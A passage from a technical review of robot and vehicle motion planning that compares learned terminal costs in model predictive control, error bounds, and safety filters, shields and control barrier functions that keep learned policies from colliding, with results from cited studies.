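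Running the global planner again from the new position would free the robot, but Hatch and Boots warn that replanning can take a lot of computation, and can be dangerous if it takes too long. In their simulations, a very simple controller that aimed straight at each successive point on the path hit a fixed obstacle in about a third of its runs, because it did not account for noise in the robot's motion.

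### Using the planner's costs for the whole map

Global planners often compute much more than one path. Hatch and Boots use RRT#, an algorithm that searches backwards from the goal. It draws random positions, links each one to its neighbours, and stores the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each position through those links. This produces a tree of paths to the goal from all over the map. Most systems keep only the path that starts at the robot.

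Hatch and Boots instead use the whole tree as MPPI's terminal cost. For the final state $x_N$ of each sampled plan, the controller finds the tree positions $s$ within a fixed radius and computes

$$\hat V(x_N)=\min_{s}\,\big[\,\hat c(x_N,s)+V_{\text{tree}}(s)\,\big],$$

where $\hat c$ is the direct cost of travelling from $x_N$ to $s$, and $V_{\text{tree}}(s)$ is the stored cost from $s$ to the goal. If something pushes the robot off its route, its next plans end near other positions in the tree, and the controller can use their costs immediately.

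To test this, Hatch and Boots built 200 trees in four simulated environments and ran each controller five times per tree. They counted a run as a failure if the robot did not reach the goal within two minutes, either because it got stuck behind an obstacle or drifted too far from the tree. The global planner had no information about the moving obstacles.

| Robot | Obstacles | Failures with one path | Failures with the whole tree |
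|---|---|---:|---:|
| Changes velocity instantly | Fixed | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Changes velocity instantly | Fixed and moving | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Has momentum | Fixed | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Has momentum | Fixed and moving | 3.0% | 0.6% |

The whole tree helped mainly when moving obstacles forced the robot off its path. It did not always make the robot safer. For the robot without momentum, the share of arrivals that involved a collision rose from 2.0% to 3.3% among moving obstacles, though the share of all runs that ended in a collision-free arrival also rose, from about 91% to 95%. Each control cycle took 15 milliseconds with the tree and 7 with the single path.

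The method can fail at thin walls. To save time, the controller ignores obstacles when it computes $\hat c$, so it can link a plan's final state to a tree position on the far side of a wall. In the earlier grid example, a radius of two cells would give the vehicle's starting cell a terminal cost of 10 instead of 24, and the vehicle would stay behind the wall. Hatch and Boots avoid this by choosing a radius too small to reach across their obstacles. But a plan that ends with no tree position inside the radius has infinite cost, so if the robot strays too far from the tree, every plan has infinite cost and the controller cannot choose between them.

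A tree of positions also leaves out speed, which was the problem in Ögren and Leonard's T-shaped corridor. It helps the car behind the lorry only once the map marks the street as closed. The stored costs then decrease along the side street, so a five-second plan that turns into it can have a lower total cost than waiting.

### Learning the terminal cost

A neural network can estimate the remaining cost from more than position, for example from speed, joint angles or the movement of nearby people. Lowrey, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, introduced an influential method of this kind, known as POLO. The controller acts by MPC, with the network's current estimate as the terminal cost, and stores the states it visits. At intervals, the training program solves a planning problem from some of those states and fits the network to the results:

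$$\hat V(x)\;\leftarrow\;\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\ell(x_k,u_k)+\gamma^N\hat V(x_N).$$

One-step temporal-difference learning moves information about the goal back by one step per update, whereas this moves it back by $N$.

In one of POLO's tests, a simulated humanoid started on its back and earned more reward the higher it raised its body. With a short horizon, plain MPC made it sit up quickly and then stay there, because standing up required a longer sequence of movements than the horizon covered. With the learned terminal value, the humanoid learned to stand up consistently after 96 seconds of simulated experience. The planner had an exact model of the system it controlled, which a planner for a vehicle on the road would lack.

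POLO can learn the value of a route only if it visits that route during training. It therefore trains six networks and raises the score of states on which they disagree, which draws the planner towards unfamiliar places. In a simulated maze with no rewards, this made a point robot explore every corridor. This way of exploring may not be enough for longer routes. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (2023) reports that an adapted version of POLO did much worse in a large maze than in smaller environments, although that version was based on a reconstruction because no official code was available.

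TD-MPC, which Hansen, Wang and Su introduced in 2022, learns the model as well. One network compresses the observation into a short list of numbers, and others predict how those numbers will change, the reward for each step and the value of the final state. The planner searches within this compressed representation. TD-MPC2 extended the method to many tasks at once. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies a learned value at every waypoint of the plan as well as at its end.

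These methods usually express obstacles as penalties. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (Jordana, Kleff and colleagues, 2025) combines a learned terminal cost with hard constraints. Its training method resembles POLO's but uses no discount, and it trains the network to predict zero remaining cost at the goal. In a simple simulation, a point robot had to move round an obstacle while planning only ten steps (0.2 seconds) ahead. It got stuck in a corner of the obstacle without the learned cost but reached the target with it.

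The team then repeated the comparison on a real industrial arm that had to move back and forth between two targets with a thin rod between them. Both controllers planned half a second ahead and started their solvers from the same guess, so they differed only in the terminal cost. Plain MPC tried to pass under the rod and stayed there. The other controller lifted the arm over the rod and reached the target, even though lifting the arm at first had a higher cost than standing still. This is unusually direct evidence that a terminal cost can free a machine that is safe but stuck, though an arm beside a rod is much simpler than a car in traffic.

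The network took the positions of the target and the rod as inputs, because a learned cost otherwise applies to only one task. Morita, Yamamori and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Goal-Conditioned Terminal Value Estimation for Real-time and Multi-task Model Predictive Control* and also give their network the goal as an input. A car's network needs the destination as an input too, since it changes with every trip.

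When Jordana and colleagues turned the rod to angles outside the training range, the arm sometimes got stuck again but still stayed within its constraints. A bad terminal cost therefore made the arm less successful without making it unsafe. The solver did not always finish in time, which caused some small constraint violations, but the safety margin around the arm was large enough to absorb them.

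Learned terminal costs can also save computing time. *TD-CD-MPPI* (Crestaz, De Matteis and colleagues, 2026) used one on a four-legged robot. On flat ground, the controller earned about as much reward with an eight-step horizon as an existing MPPI method did with 16 steps, and it took 7 milliseconds per cycle instead of 15.3. The terminal-cost network was trained only on flat ground, but the controller also worked on slopes and stairs.

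| Terrain and horizon | Existing method with penalties: runs completed | With learned terminal cost: runs completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slope, 10 steps | 30% | 100% |
| Slope, 20 steps | 100% | 100% |
| Stairs, 10 steps | 5% | 85% |
| Stairs, 20 steps | 50% | 85% |

These differences are large even with 20 runs per entry. But the new controller also handled constraints differently, reducing the weight of all later rewards after a violation, so the table does not isolate the effect of the terminal cost. The team also ran the controller without its terminal cost and reported that it kept to its constraints about as well but again performed poorly with short horizons. A run counted as completed if the robot did not fall or otherwise end it early, so completing a run does not show that the robot can find a way to a distant goal.

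*TACTIC* (2026) tested that ability more closely with a robot arm that had to get through a maze. The arm succeeded in six of ten trials with a learned terminal value and in two of ten without it. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

### How much a wrong estimate can cost

If the terminal cost $\hat V$ differs from the true cost-to-go $V^*$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, discounting reduces the error in the estimated cost of an $N$-step plan to at most $\gamma^N\varepsilon$. The planner may overestimate the cost of the best plan by that much and underestimate the cost of another by the same amount, so the plan it picks can be worse than the best one by at most $2\gamma^N\varepsilon$.

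If the vehicle carries out the whole plan and then makes a new one, it can lose the same amount again $N$ steps later, and so on. The total loss is at most

$$2\gamma^N\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma^N+\gamma^{2N}+\dots\big)=\frac{2\gamma^N\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^N}.$$

Lowrey and colleagues give this as a bound for MPC. Their proof assumes that the vehicle's first $N$ actions form one optimised plan, but MPC normally replans after every action. With replanning, the loss can recur at every step, and the same reasoning gives the weaker bound $2\gamma^N\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The table shows both bounds for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$.

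| Horizon $N$ | Largest loss if the vehicle completes each plan | Largest loss if it replans after every action |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| 30 | 57 | 1,479 |
| 100 | 12 | 732 |

Because the vehicle replans every cycle, errors in the estimate can keep it from ever setting off. Suppose the estimate is exact except at two points on a detour. It is 10 too low at the point 29 steps along and 10 too high at the point 30 steps along. With a 30-step horizon, a plan to leave now ends at the 30-step point, while a plan to wait one step and then leave ends at the 29-step point. The errors make the cost of waiting look 14.8 lower than it is. If a one-step delay really adds less than that to the cost, the vehicle waits. In the next cycle it faces the same choice and waits again, although every plan it makes includes setting off.

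If no step costs more than 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 is then a tenth of the largest possible total, and a bound above 100 is uninformative. The first bound falls below 100 at 19 steps and the second at 299. Real losses are usually far smaller than these bounds, because the bounds assume the worst possible arrangement of errors.

Both bounds also require a perfect model and a solver that always finds the best plan. The value of $\varepsilon$ must cover the worst error in any state, so a low average error on test data is not enough. If the outcome of an action is partly random, the planner must optimise rules for responding to what happens, since a fixed list of actions may do worse. The discount factor must also be below 1, so the formulas give no limit for undiscounted methods such as Jordana and colleagues'.

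Model errors, by contrast, matter more as the horizon grows, because they accumulate along the plan. *Model Predictive Actor-Critic* (2021) adds to POLO's bound a term proportional to the model error and to $(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 1 for a one-step plan, 26 for 30 steps and 63 for 100 steps. A longer horizon therefore makes the controller depend less on the learned value and more on the model.

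The best horizon lies somewhere in between, but engineers rarely know either error well enough to calculate it. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use the learned estimate at every step of the plan instead. If $\hat Q$ is the learned cost of taking an action and acting well afterwards, their blended estimate at step $i$ is

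$$Q^\lambda_i=(1-\lambda)\,\hat Q_i+\lambda\,\big(\ell_i+\gamma\,Q^\lambda_{i+1}\big).$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary MPC with a terminal cost, and with $\lambda=0$ the controller does not use the model. Training starts with a high $\lambda$, while the network is still poor, and lowers it as the network improves. In simulated manipulation tasks with deliberately wrong models, the method performed about as well as MPC with the correct model.

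### How optimisation exploits errors

A solver searches for the lowest total cost, so it tends to pick plans whose cost the network has underestimated. Suppose that 1,000 plans have the same true cost and that the network's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the lowest estimate will, on average, cost about 3.2 more than estimated. Searching more plans makes the problem worse. POLO's value function had a milder form of this problem. It worked well at the end of a 64-step plan, but picking actions greedily from it did not give good results.

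Training can amplify these errors, because the estimate for one state depends on the estimate for the next state, which the controller may have chosen only because its estimate was high. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) found that TD-MPC2 overestimated future rewards by a tolerable amount in simple tasks, but by a very large amount in tasks with many joints to control, where the error did not shrink with training. The paper's remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the actions already in the training data, so that the network has to evaluate fewer unfamiliar actions.

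Part of the error arises because TD-MPC2 uses two controllers. The value network learns the value of following a policy network, but the planner, which usually acts better, drives the robot. *DPMPC* (2026) shows that this mismatch adds an error that disappears only if the policy network chooses actions the same way the planner does. A standard policy network produces a single cluster of likely actions, while the planner may go left one time and right another. The paper therefore uses a diffusion model, which can represent several clusters.

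Learned values can also be too pessimistic. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner. It greatly underestimated the value of good actions and predicted nearly the same value for every run, probably because it had never encountered the better ones. With planning during training, the errors were much smaller. This kind of error could keep a car behind the lorry, because if the network assigns the side street no higher a value than the car's current position, the terminal cost does not favour turning.

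Engineers can limit the effect of errors in the estimate in several ways. A longer horizon replaces more of the estimate with simulated costs. When Jordana and colleagues used a learned cost to swing up a simulated pendulum, lengthening the plan from one step to 20 lowered the total cost from 4.57 to 4.41. Hard constraints keep the planner from accepting a collision within the plan in order to reach a state with a favorable estimate. Training the network on the states where plans end also helps. Crestaz and colleagues generated training data by running the controller onward from the final states of many sampled plans.

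None of these measures guarantees that a plan ends in a safe place, so the planner still needs a terminal set or a similar constraint.

### A learned value in a moving crowd

*RAY-TOLD* (Han, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested a learned terminal value on a simulated car-like robot crossing a 20-by-10-metre area with 40 to 60 moving obstacles. The robot planned three seconds ahead and had 30 seconds to travel 18 metres. In the full method, a learned policy also proposes a sequence of actions, and MPPI draws a fixed share of its 256 samples around that sequence instead of around its previous plan. The planner still simulates every sample with a kinematic bicycle model. Each version drove 100 episodes.

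| Controller | Arrived | Collided | Average distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MPPI | 89% | 11% | 0.19 m |
| With learned terminal value | 89% | 11% | 0.17 m |
| With learned value and 10% policy samples | 94% | 6% | 0.18 m |
| With learned value and 20% policy samples | 91% | 9% | 0.18 m |

The learned value on its own changed neither the success rate nor the collision rate. It reduced the average distance to obstacles, which the paper lists as a 10.5% improvement, although less clearance is normally a disadvantage. The planner did better only when the policy supplied some of the samples, which changed where the planner searched, as the learned starting plans did on the motorway. The gain was only five episodes in 100, for the best of three settings, so it could be chance.

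Han, Lee and Kang present the learned value as a way to keep MPPI from getting trapped, for instance in U-shaped obstacles. Their test could not show this, because no robot ran out of time, even under plain MPPI. Arrivals and collisions add up to 100% in every row of their results. The area contained no fixed obstacles, and any gap that closed in the moving crowd would probably have reopened soon.

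The result therefore does not contradict *Search-Informed MPPI for Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Monte Carlo Tree Expansion* (2026), which argues that better sampling alone cannot make up for a short lookahead among obstacles that form traps. To test whether a learned value can free a stuck robot, researchers would have to start with scenes where plain MPPI times out.

### Learning the costs within the plan

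A network can also change the stage costs, rather than add a cost at the end of the plan, so that a short plan begins the same way as a long one. For example, if a sharp bend lies beyond the horizon, the network can raise the penalty on speed before the planner reaches the bend. The hybrid controller at the intersection did something similar when its policy chose the reference speed.

*VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner with a horizon of six steps to imitate one with a horizon of 25, in simulated races of a small car. The long-horizon teacher had exact knowledge of the track. In each cycle it computed two trajectories that had to share their first step, one for speed and one that kept the car within the area its camera could see. The short-horizon student received only what a perception program extracted from camera images. A neural network set the student's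 cost weights for each step, based on the curvature and edges of the visible track.

The team trained the network by comparing the student's planned trajectory with the start of the teacher's. They calculated how a small change in each weight would alter the student's plan, then adjusted the network to bring the two trajectories closer together. The student's planner kept its vehicle model and constraints throughout. Earlier work on ZipMPC used the same approach with perfect information about the track.

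The teacher lapped the test track in 7.36 seconds. The table compares three controllers that had to rely on the camera.

| Controller | Horizon | Lap time | Computing time per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-horizon planner | 25 steps | 7.39 s | 545 ms |
| Short-horizon planner, fixed weights | 6 steps | 7.91 s | 35 ms |
| VIGOR-MPC | 6 steps | 7.44 s | 32 ms |

VIGOR-MPC reduced computing time by 94%, but the short-horizon planner with fixed weights reduced it almost as much, so the saving came from the shorter horizon. Learning recovered about 90% of the lap time lost by shortening the horizon. The benefit of learning was larger in a simulated drone race, where the long-horizon planner took 7.62 seconds, VIGOR-MPC 7.82 and the short-horizon planner with fixed weights 9.97.

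With obstacles placed at random along the track, VIGOR-MPC completed 99 of 100 laps. In the other, the car stopped in front of an obstacle. A second network, trained to imitate the same teacher, set the steering and motor torque directly, with no planner. It crashed in 89 of the same 100 layouts, although it was larger than VIGOR-MPC's network and received the same inputs. Keeping the constraints in a planner evidently helped a great deal here, though a policy trained by letting it drive and correcting its mistakes might have done better than one trained only to copy.

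On layouts with twice as many obstacles, VIGOR-MPC completed 94% of laps. Without memory of earlier camera images, it completed 46%, because obstacles could drop out of view as the car turned. These rates do not show whether the incomplete laps ended in crashes or stops. On a real one-tenth-scale car, VIGOR-MPC completed its laps, while the short-horizon planner with fixed weights ran into the track boundary. The car needed an external motion-capture system to measure its speed.

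Trisovic and colleagues note that they can't guarantee the student's safety unless it imitates the teacher exactly. The obstacles also had to stand to the left or right of the track's centre line, so the car never had to choose a side. A student trained this way can learn to anticipate only what its teacher plans for. On a racetrack, extending the teacher's horizon beyond 30 steps did not improve its lap time further. In the blocked street, a teacher with a five-second horizon would stay behind the lorry, and a student that imitated it perfectly would do the same.

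## Using prediction as a safety layer under a learned policy

A learned policy trained on blocked streets may propose turning into the side street even when the benefit doesn't appear in any five-second plan. Engineers can therefore let the policy choose where to go and use prediction only in a *safety filter*, which checks that each action is safe. The filter passes an action on unchanged if it can show that a safe continuation exists, and changes it otherwise. The prediction only has to extend until the vehicle can reach a safe state, which for a car usually means long enough to stop.

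### Finding the nearest safe action

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, built such a filter from an MPC problem. They kept the vehicle model, the constraints and the terminal set, but replaced the cost function with the distance between the plan's first action and the action $u_{\text{prop}}$ that the policy proposes:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x(t),\;\; x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal X_f .$$

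The later actions in the plan don't affect the objective. They only show that a safe continuation exists. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The solver looks for a plan that starts as close as possible to that action, satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set.
3. If it finds one, the vehicle applies the first action and the filter keeps the rest as a backup.
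4. If it finds none, the solver tries again with a horizon one step shorter. The rest of the last backup is a valid plan of that length.
5. If full-length plans keep failing, the vehicle follows ever shorter plans into the terminal set, where a controller already known to be safe takes over.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s, 12 metres from a wall. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next 0.2 seconds. The car would then be 9.96 metres from the wall and need 10.8 metres to stop. The safe action closest to the proposal is to hold speed, which leaves the car 10 metres from the wall, exactly the distance it needs to stop. In the next cycle, full braking is the only safe action.

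If the model is exact and a valid plan exists at the start, the vehicle never breaks a constraint, whatever the policy proposes. For a model learned from data, Wabersich and Zeilinger prove the weaker result that the vehicle stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, as long as the model's error is small enough. The filter allows for that error by tightening the limits along the plan.

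One test of this filter used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. In that test, the limits shrank by 2% at the first predicted step and by about 38% at the twentieth. The terminal set lay around the hanging position, so every backup plan led back down, away from the goal. The policy still learned to swing the pendulum up within eight practice runs, without breaking a limit. The same policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

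Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later warned in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small departures from the assumed model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the filter works. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs up-to-date state estimates and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

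### Switching to a backup policy

*Model predictive shielding* (MPS) avoids the optimisation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) pairs the learned policy with a backup policy, such as full braking. In each cycle, the shield simulates one step of the learned policy and then up to $N$ steps of the backup. If the backup reaches a state where the robot can safely remain, the robot takes the learned action. Otherwise it takes the backup's action.

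For the car near the wall, the proposed acceleration fails the test and the shield brakes at 5 m/s², although holding speed for one more step would have been safe. The shield intervenes less precisely than it could, but it is simple and quick to compute because it only has to simulate. The backup can even be a neural network, because the shield tests the backup's actions before relying on them.

The safety proof uses the same induction as the proof for fail-safe trajectories. It assumes known, deterministic dynamics, accurate perception and a safe starting state. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances, where absolute safety generally cannot be guaranteed.

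Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The learned policy, trained on runs of 200 steps, almost never kept the pole within its safe angle in runs of 1,000 steps, while the shielded version always did. Bastani also tried a backup that could hold the pole steady near a resting state but not return to one. The cart stayed safe but barely moved, because the shield rejected every action that would take it out of the states where the backup could hold the pole steady.

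### How a filter can hold a vehicle still

Suppose a car has stopped at the minimum distance behind the lorry and its policy proposes creeping forward. The nearest safe action is to stay put, so the filter substitutes that. The scene is unchanged in the next cycle, so a policy without memory or randomness proposes the same action and the filter makes the same correction, indefinitely. A longer filter horizon would not help, because the filter's objective does not reward progress.

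A backup policy can also undo a vehicle's progress. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a safe pocket on one side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. A simple controller drove the robot towards its goal, and the backup policy drove it into the pocket. Under MPS, the robot retreated whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal.

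For example, suppose the goal is nine metres beyond the pocket, the robot drives at 1.5 m/s and the obstacle arrives in eight seconds. The robot could reach the goal in six seconds. But after four seconds it is six metres out and needs four more seconds to get back to the pocket, so the shield turns it round, even though it would be safe at the goal in two more seconds.

Another filter, called gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the robot can follow its original controller and still switch to a working backup. In this example, it finds that the robot can drive for six seconds and then stay at the goal. In Kim and colleagues' simulations with gatekeeper, the robot reached the goal and the original controller acted in 87.5% of time steps, compared with 55.3% under MPS. These averages cover only five trials, but Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper accepts the original action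 in every state where MPS does.

Because it searches ahead, gatekeeper again needs a sufficiently long horizon. With a short one, it behaves almost like MPS. In the hallway it searched up to 10 seconds ahead and simulated the backup for another 12. This requires predicting the obstacle's movement over that whole time, which would rarely be possible in a real crowd.

Shielding can also stop a policy from learning the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which the goal is inside two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. When the robot tried to pass through the first opening, the MPS backup pushed it back out. By the end of training, the robot still could not get past the first wall in most runs. Interventions often became more frequent during training because the policy learned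 to head straight for the goal and the wall kept blocking it.

Their alternative replaces the backup's action with the first step of a five-step plan. The ordinary backup must still be able to save the robot from every state in the plan. The policy's learned value function scores the plan's final state. In the hardest version of the task, for a robot that could accelerate in any direction, the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0 and interventions fell from 240 to 24 per episode. The method needs an exact model, and planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, which is too slow for a car.

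Some filters protect the task as well as safety. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes one that intervenes only when an action would make the task impossible to complete. This filter does not guarantee completion, because a car may keep waiting as long as it could still arrive later. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) adds a deadline: a robot may leave a given set of states only if it can return within a fixed time. A patrol robot could use this rule to get back to its charger.

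### Resting points at the edge of an obstacle

A *control barrier function* $h$ lets a filter test an action without simulating what follows. $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the unsafe region, and the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall. If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, a typical rule lets the robot approach at up to 1 m/s from one metre away and up to 0.1 m/s from 10 centimetres away.

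A common design combines this rule with a measure of progress $V$, called a control Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. It chooses the command $u$ by solving a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints:

$$\min_{u,s}\;\lVert u\rVert^2+p\,s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot V(x,u)\le -c_1V(x)+s,\qquad \dot h(x,u)\ge -c_2h(x).$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the required rate of progress and the permitted rate of approach. Safety is a hard constraint, but the slack $s$ lets the robot fall short of the required progress, with a penalty set by $p$. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a robot under this controller can come to rest at the edge of an obstacle and return there after a small push.

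In their example, a robot can move in any direction, the goal is at $(0,0)$, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred at $(0,3)$. Progress is measured by $V=\tfrac12(6x^2+y^2)$, so sideways errors count six times as much as forward ones. Suppose the robot reaches the top of the obstacle, at $(0,4.5)$. Moving straight down would lower $V$, but the barrier prevents it. Moving half a metre sideways along the edge would raise $V$ from 10.1 to 10.5, so the program's solution is to stand still.

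The robot would have to move about 1.37 metres to the side before $V$ began to fall along the edge. From any point on the edge closer to the top, it slides back to the top. Even a robot that started well to the side, at $(4,4)$, failed to reach the goal. With equal weights on both errors, the top is still a resting point, but any small push sends the robot round the obstacle. For this obstacle, the trap becomes stable when the sideways weight is more than three times the forward weight. A flat wall traps the robot even with equal weights, because the point on the wall opposite the goal has the lowest $V$.

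A barrier filter under a learned policy can also stall the vehicle, without any $V$. If the policy's command points straight into the obstacle, the nearest permitted command at the edge is zero. Kim and colleagues also tested a filter whose barrier function came from simulating the retreat to the pocket, and it too kept the robot from ever reaching the end of the hallway.

Reis and colleagues propose rotating $V$ around the goal as the robot nears an obstacle. An extra constraint keeps the direction that lowers $V$ from pointing straight into the obstacle, so some sideways movement always counts as progress. In their simulations, every robot that had been trapped reached the goal. Their proof rules out resting points at the obstacle's edge but doesn't show that the robot will reach the goal. It also assumes that the robot can move directly in any direction, which a car cannot do. *On the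 Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) offers another modification of the program.

Two robots that meet head-on can block each other in a similar way if their filters make matching corrections. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) breaks the symmetry by giving the two robots unequal weights, and adds barriers that require progress towards intermediate waypoints.

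### A safety function that guides a sampler

A precomputed safety function can keep the planner's proposals safe before any final check. Didier, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral*, tested this on a simulated car in a cluttered area, with an MPPI sampler in place of the learned policy. Each controller had 20 seconds to drive the car from start to goal, and all were tested on the same 100 random pairs of start and goal.

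| Controller | Arrived without a collision | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient-based MPC, soft constraints | 26% | 71% | 3% |
| Sampler filtered by the safety function | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Combined method | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The safety function is the Hamilton–Jacobi safety value that Derajić's networks approximate. The combined method uses it in three stages:

1. MPPI simulates 100 command sequences. Wherever a sequence would take the car out of the safe set, the safest available action replaces the sampled one.
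2. MPPI averages the sequences, which can give an unsafe plan even if every sequence is safe.
3. A gradient-based solver starts from the average and looks for a nearby plan that satisfies the constraints. Its solution becomes the centre of the next cycle's samples.

The ordinary MPC usually failed because its solver got stuck in a poor local optimum or found no valid plan. Starting the same solver from the sampler's average raised the success rate from 26% to 82%, though 15% of runs still ended in a collision. Only the full combination, which also kept the plan close to the average and passed each solution back to the sampler, eliminated collisions. The 71% figure is therefore weak evidence about how MPC performs with hard constraints and a good starting guess.

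All nine of the filtered sampler's failures were timeouts, so these cars stayed safe but did not arrive in time. On successful runs, its control cost was also 55% higher than the combined method's, because the safest action is chosen without regard to the goal. The difference of five arrivals between the two methods could be due to chance.

Didier and colleagues shortened the horizon in a racing test with the same simple vehicle model. Laps took 3.9 seconds with a one-second horizon, 4.1 seconds with a 0.3-second horizon and 7.1 seconds with a 0.2-second horizon, all without collisions. The safety function accounted for danger beyond the plan, but the car still needed some lookahead to drive fast. With a 0.1-second horizon, 38% of runs ended in a collision, so the function did not make the controller safe at every horizon.

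Computing the function took about 20 minutes per map on a powerful graphics processor, and a newly parked lorry would make it out of date. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a table of the cost-to-go. Racing with realistic tyres took eight variables, so the team used the simpler model's function as an added cost term. The combined method finished 98% of those runs without a collision, but the function cannot guarantee that the car is safe because it was computed for a different model.

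### Training with the filter or adding it later

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Low-Level MPC for Multi-Agent Control*, Studt and Schildbach (2025) compared three ways of training two simulated predators to catch three faster prey. In the end-to-end design, the policy set each predator's acceleration directly. In the shielded design, MPC changed the policy's acceleration when it predicted a collision. In the guided design, the policy only chose a target point near one of the prey, and MPC drove the predator there. The table shows the hardest setting, which had obstacles and ended an episode at the first collision.

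| Design | Episodes with all prey caught | Average time to catch them | Collisions per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End-to-end | 0.8% | – | 986 |
| MPC shield | 96.6% | 145 steps | 6 |
| Learned guidance of MPC | 99.4% | 75 steps | 6 |

The shield made learning possible, probably because episodes no longer ended before the predators had learned to hunt. Guidance halved the time to catch the prey without changing the collision rate. But the designers also gave the guided policy an advantage by restricting its targets to within 10 metres of the prey. The shield was active throughout training, and the study did not test a policy that received it only afterwards.

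In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff evaluated a safety layer using recorded traffic on German motorways. The layer predicts everywhere the other vehicles might go and blocks any lane change that could lead to a collision. If no option is safe, a verified cruise controller takes over. They trained two types of network with and without the layer, then tested each trained network with and without it.

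| Training | Tested without the layer | Tested with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 95–97% arrived, about 1% collided | About 87% arrived, none collided |
| With the layer | Arrival rate 25% or 62% lower, 23–27% collided | 75% or 87% arrived, none collided |

Adding the layer after training worked at least as well as training with it. Policies trained with the layer were dangerous without it because they had never encountered the situations it prevented. Training with the layer needed a third as many steps but took 16 times as long, since the program had to check every possible manoeuvre.

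The layer prevented collisions in about 1% of runs and lowered arrivals by 8 to 10 percentage points. Some of the cars that didn't reach the goal might have done so with more time, since each scenario lasted about 12 seconds and the goal was where a human driver had ended up in that time. The other traffic was also recorded, so it could not make room for the car.

A policy trained in simulation can have its first collisions there and get a safety filter before it drives on the road. One that learns on a real vehicle needs the filter from the start, and its engineers must decide what to record when the filter replaces an action. If the training program credits the proposed action with the result of the safe one, the policy learns that the dangerous proposal was harmless. If it records only the safe action, the policy gets no direct evidence against the proposal. Banerjee and colleagues record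 both, with a large penalty for the proposal. According to *RECREG* (2026), earlier work often left this detail out.
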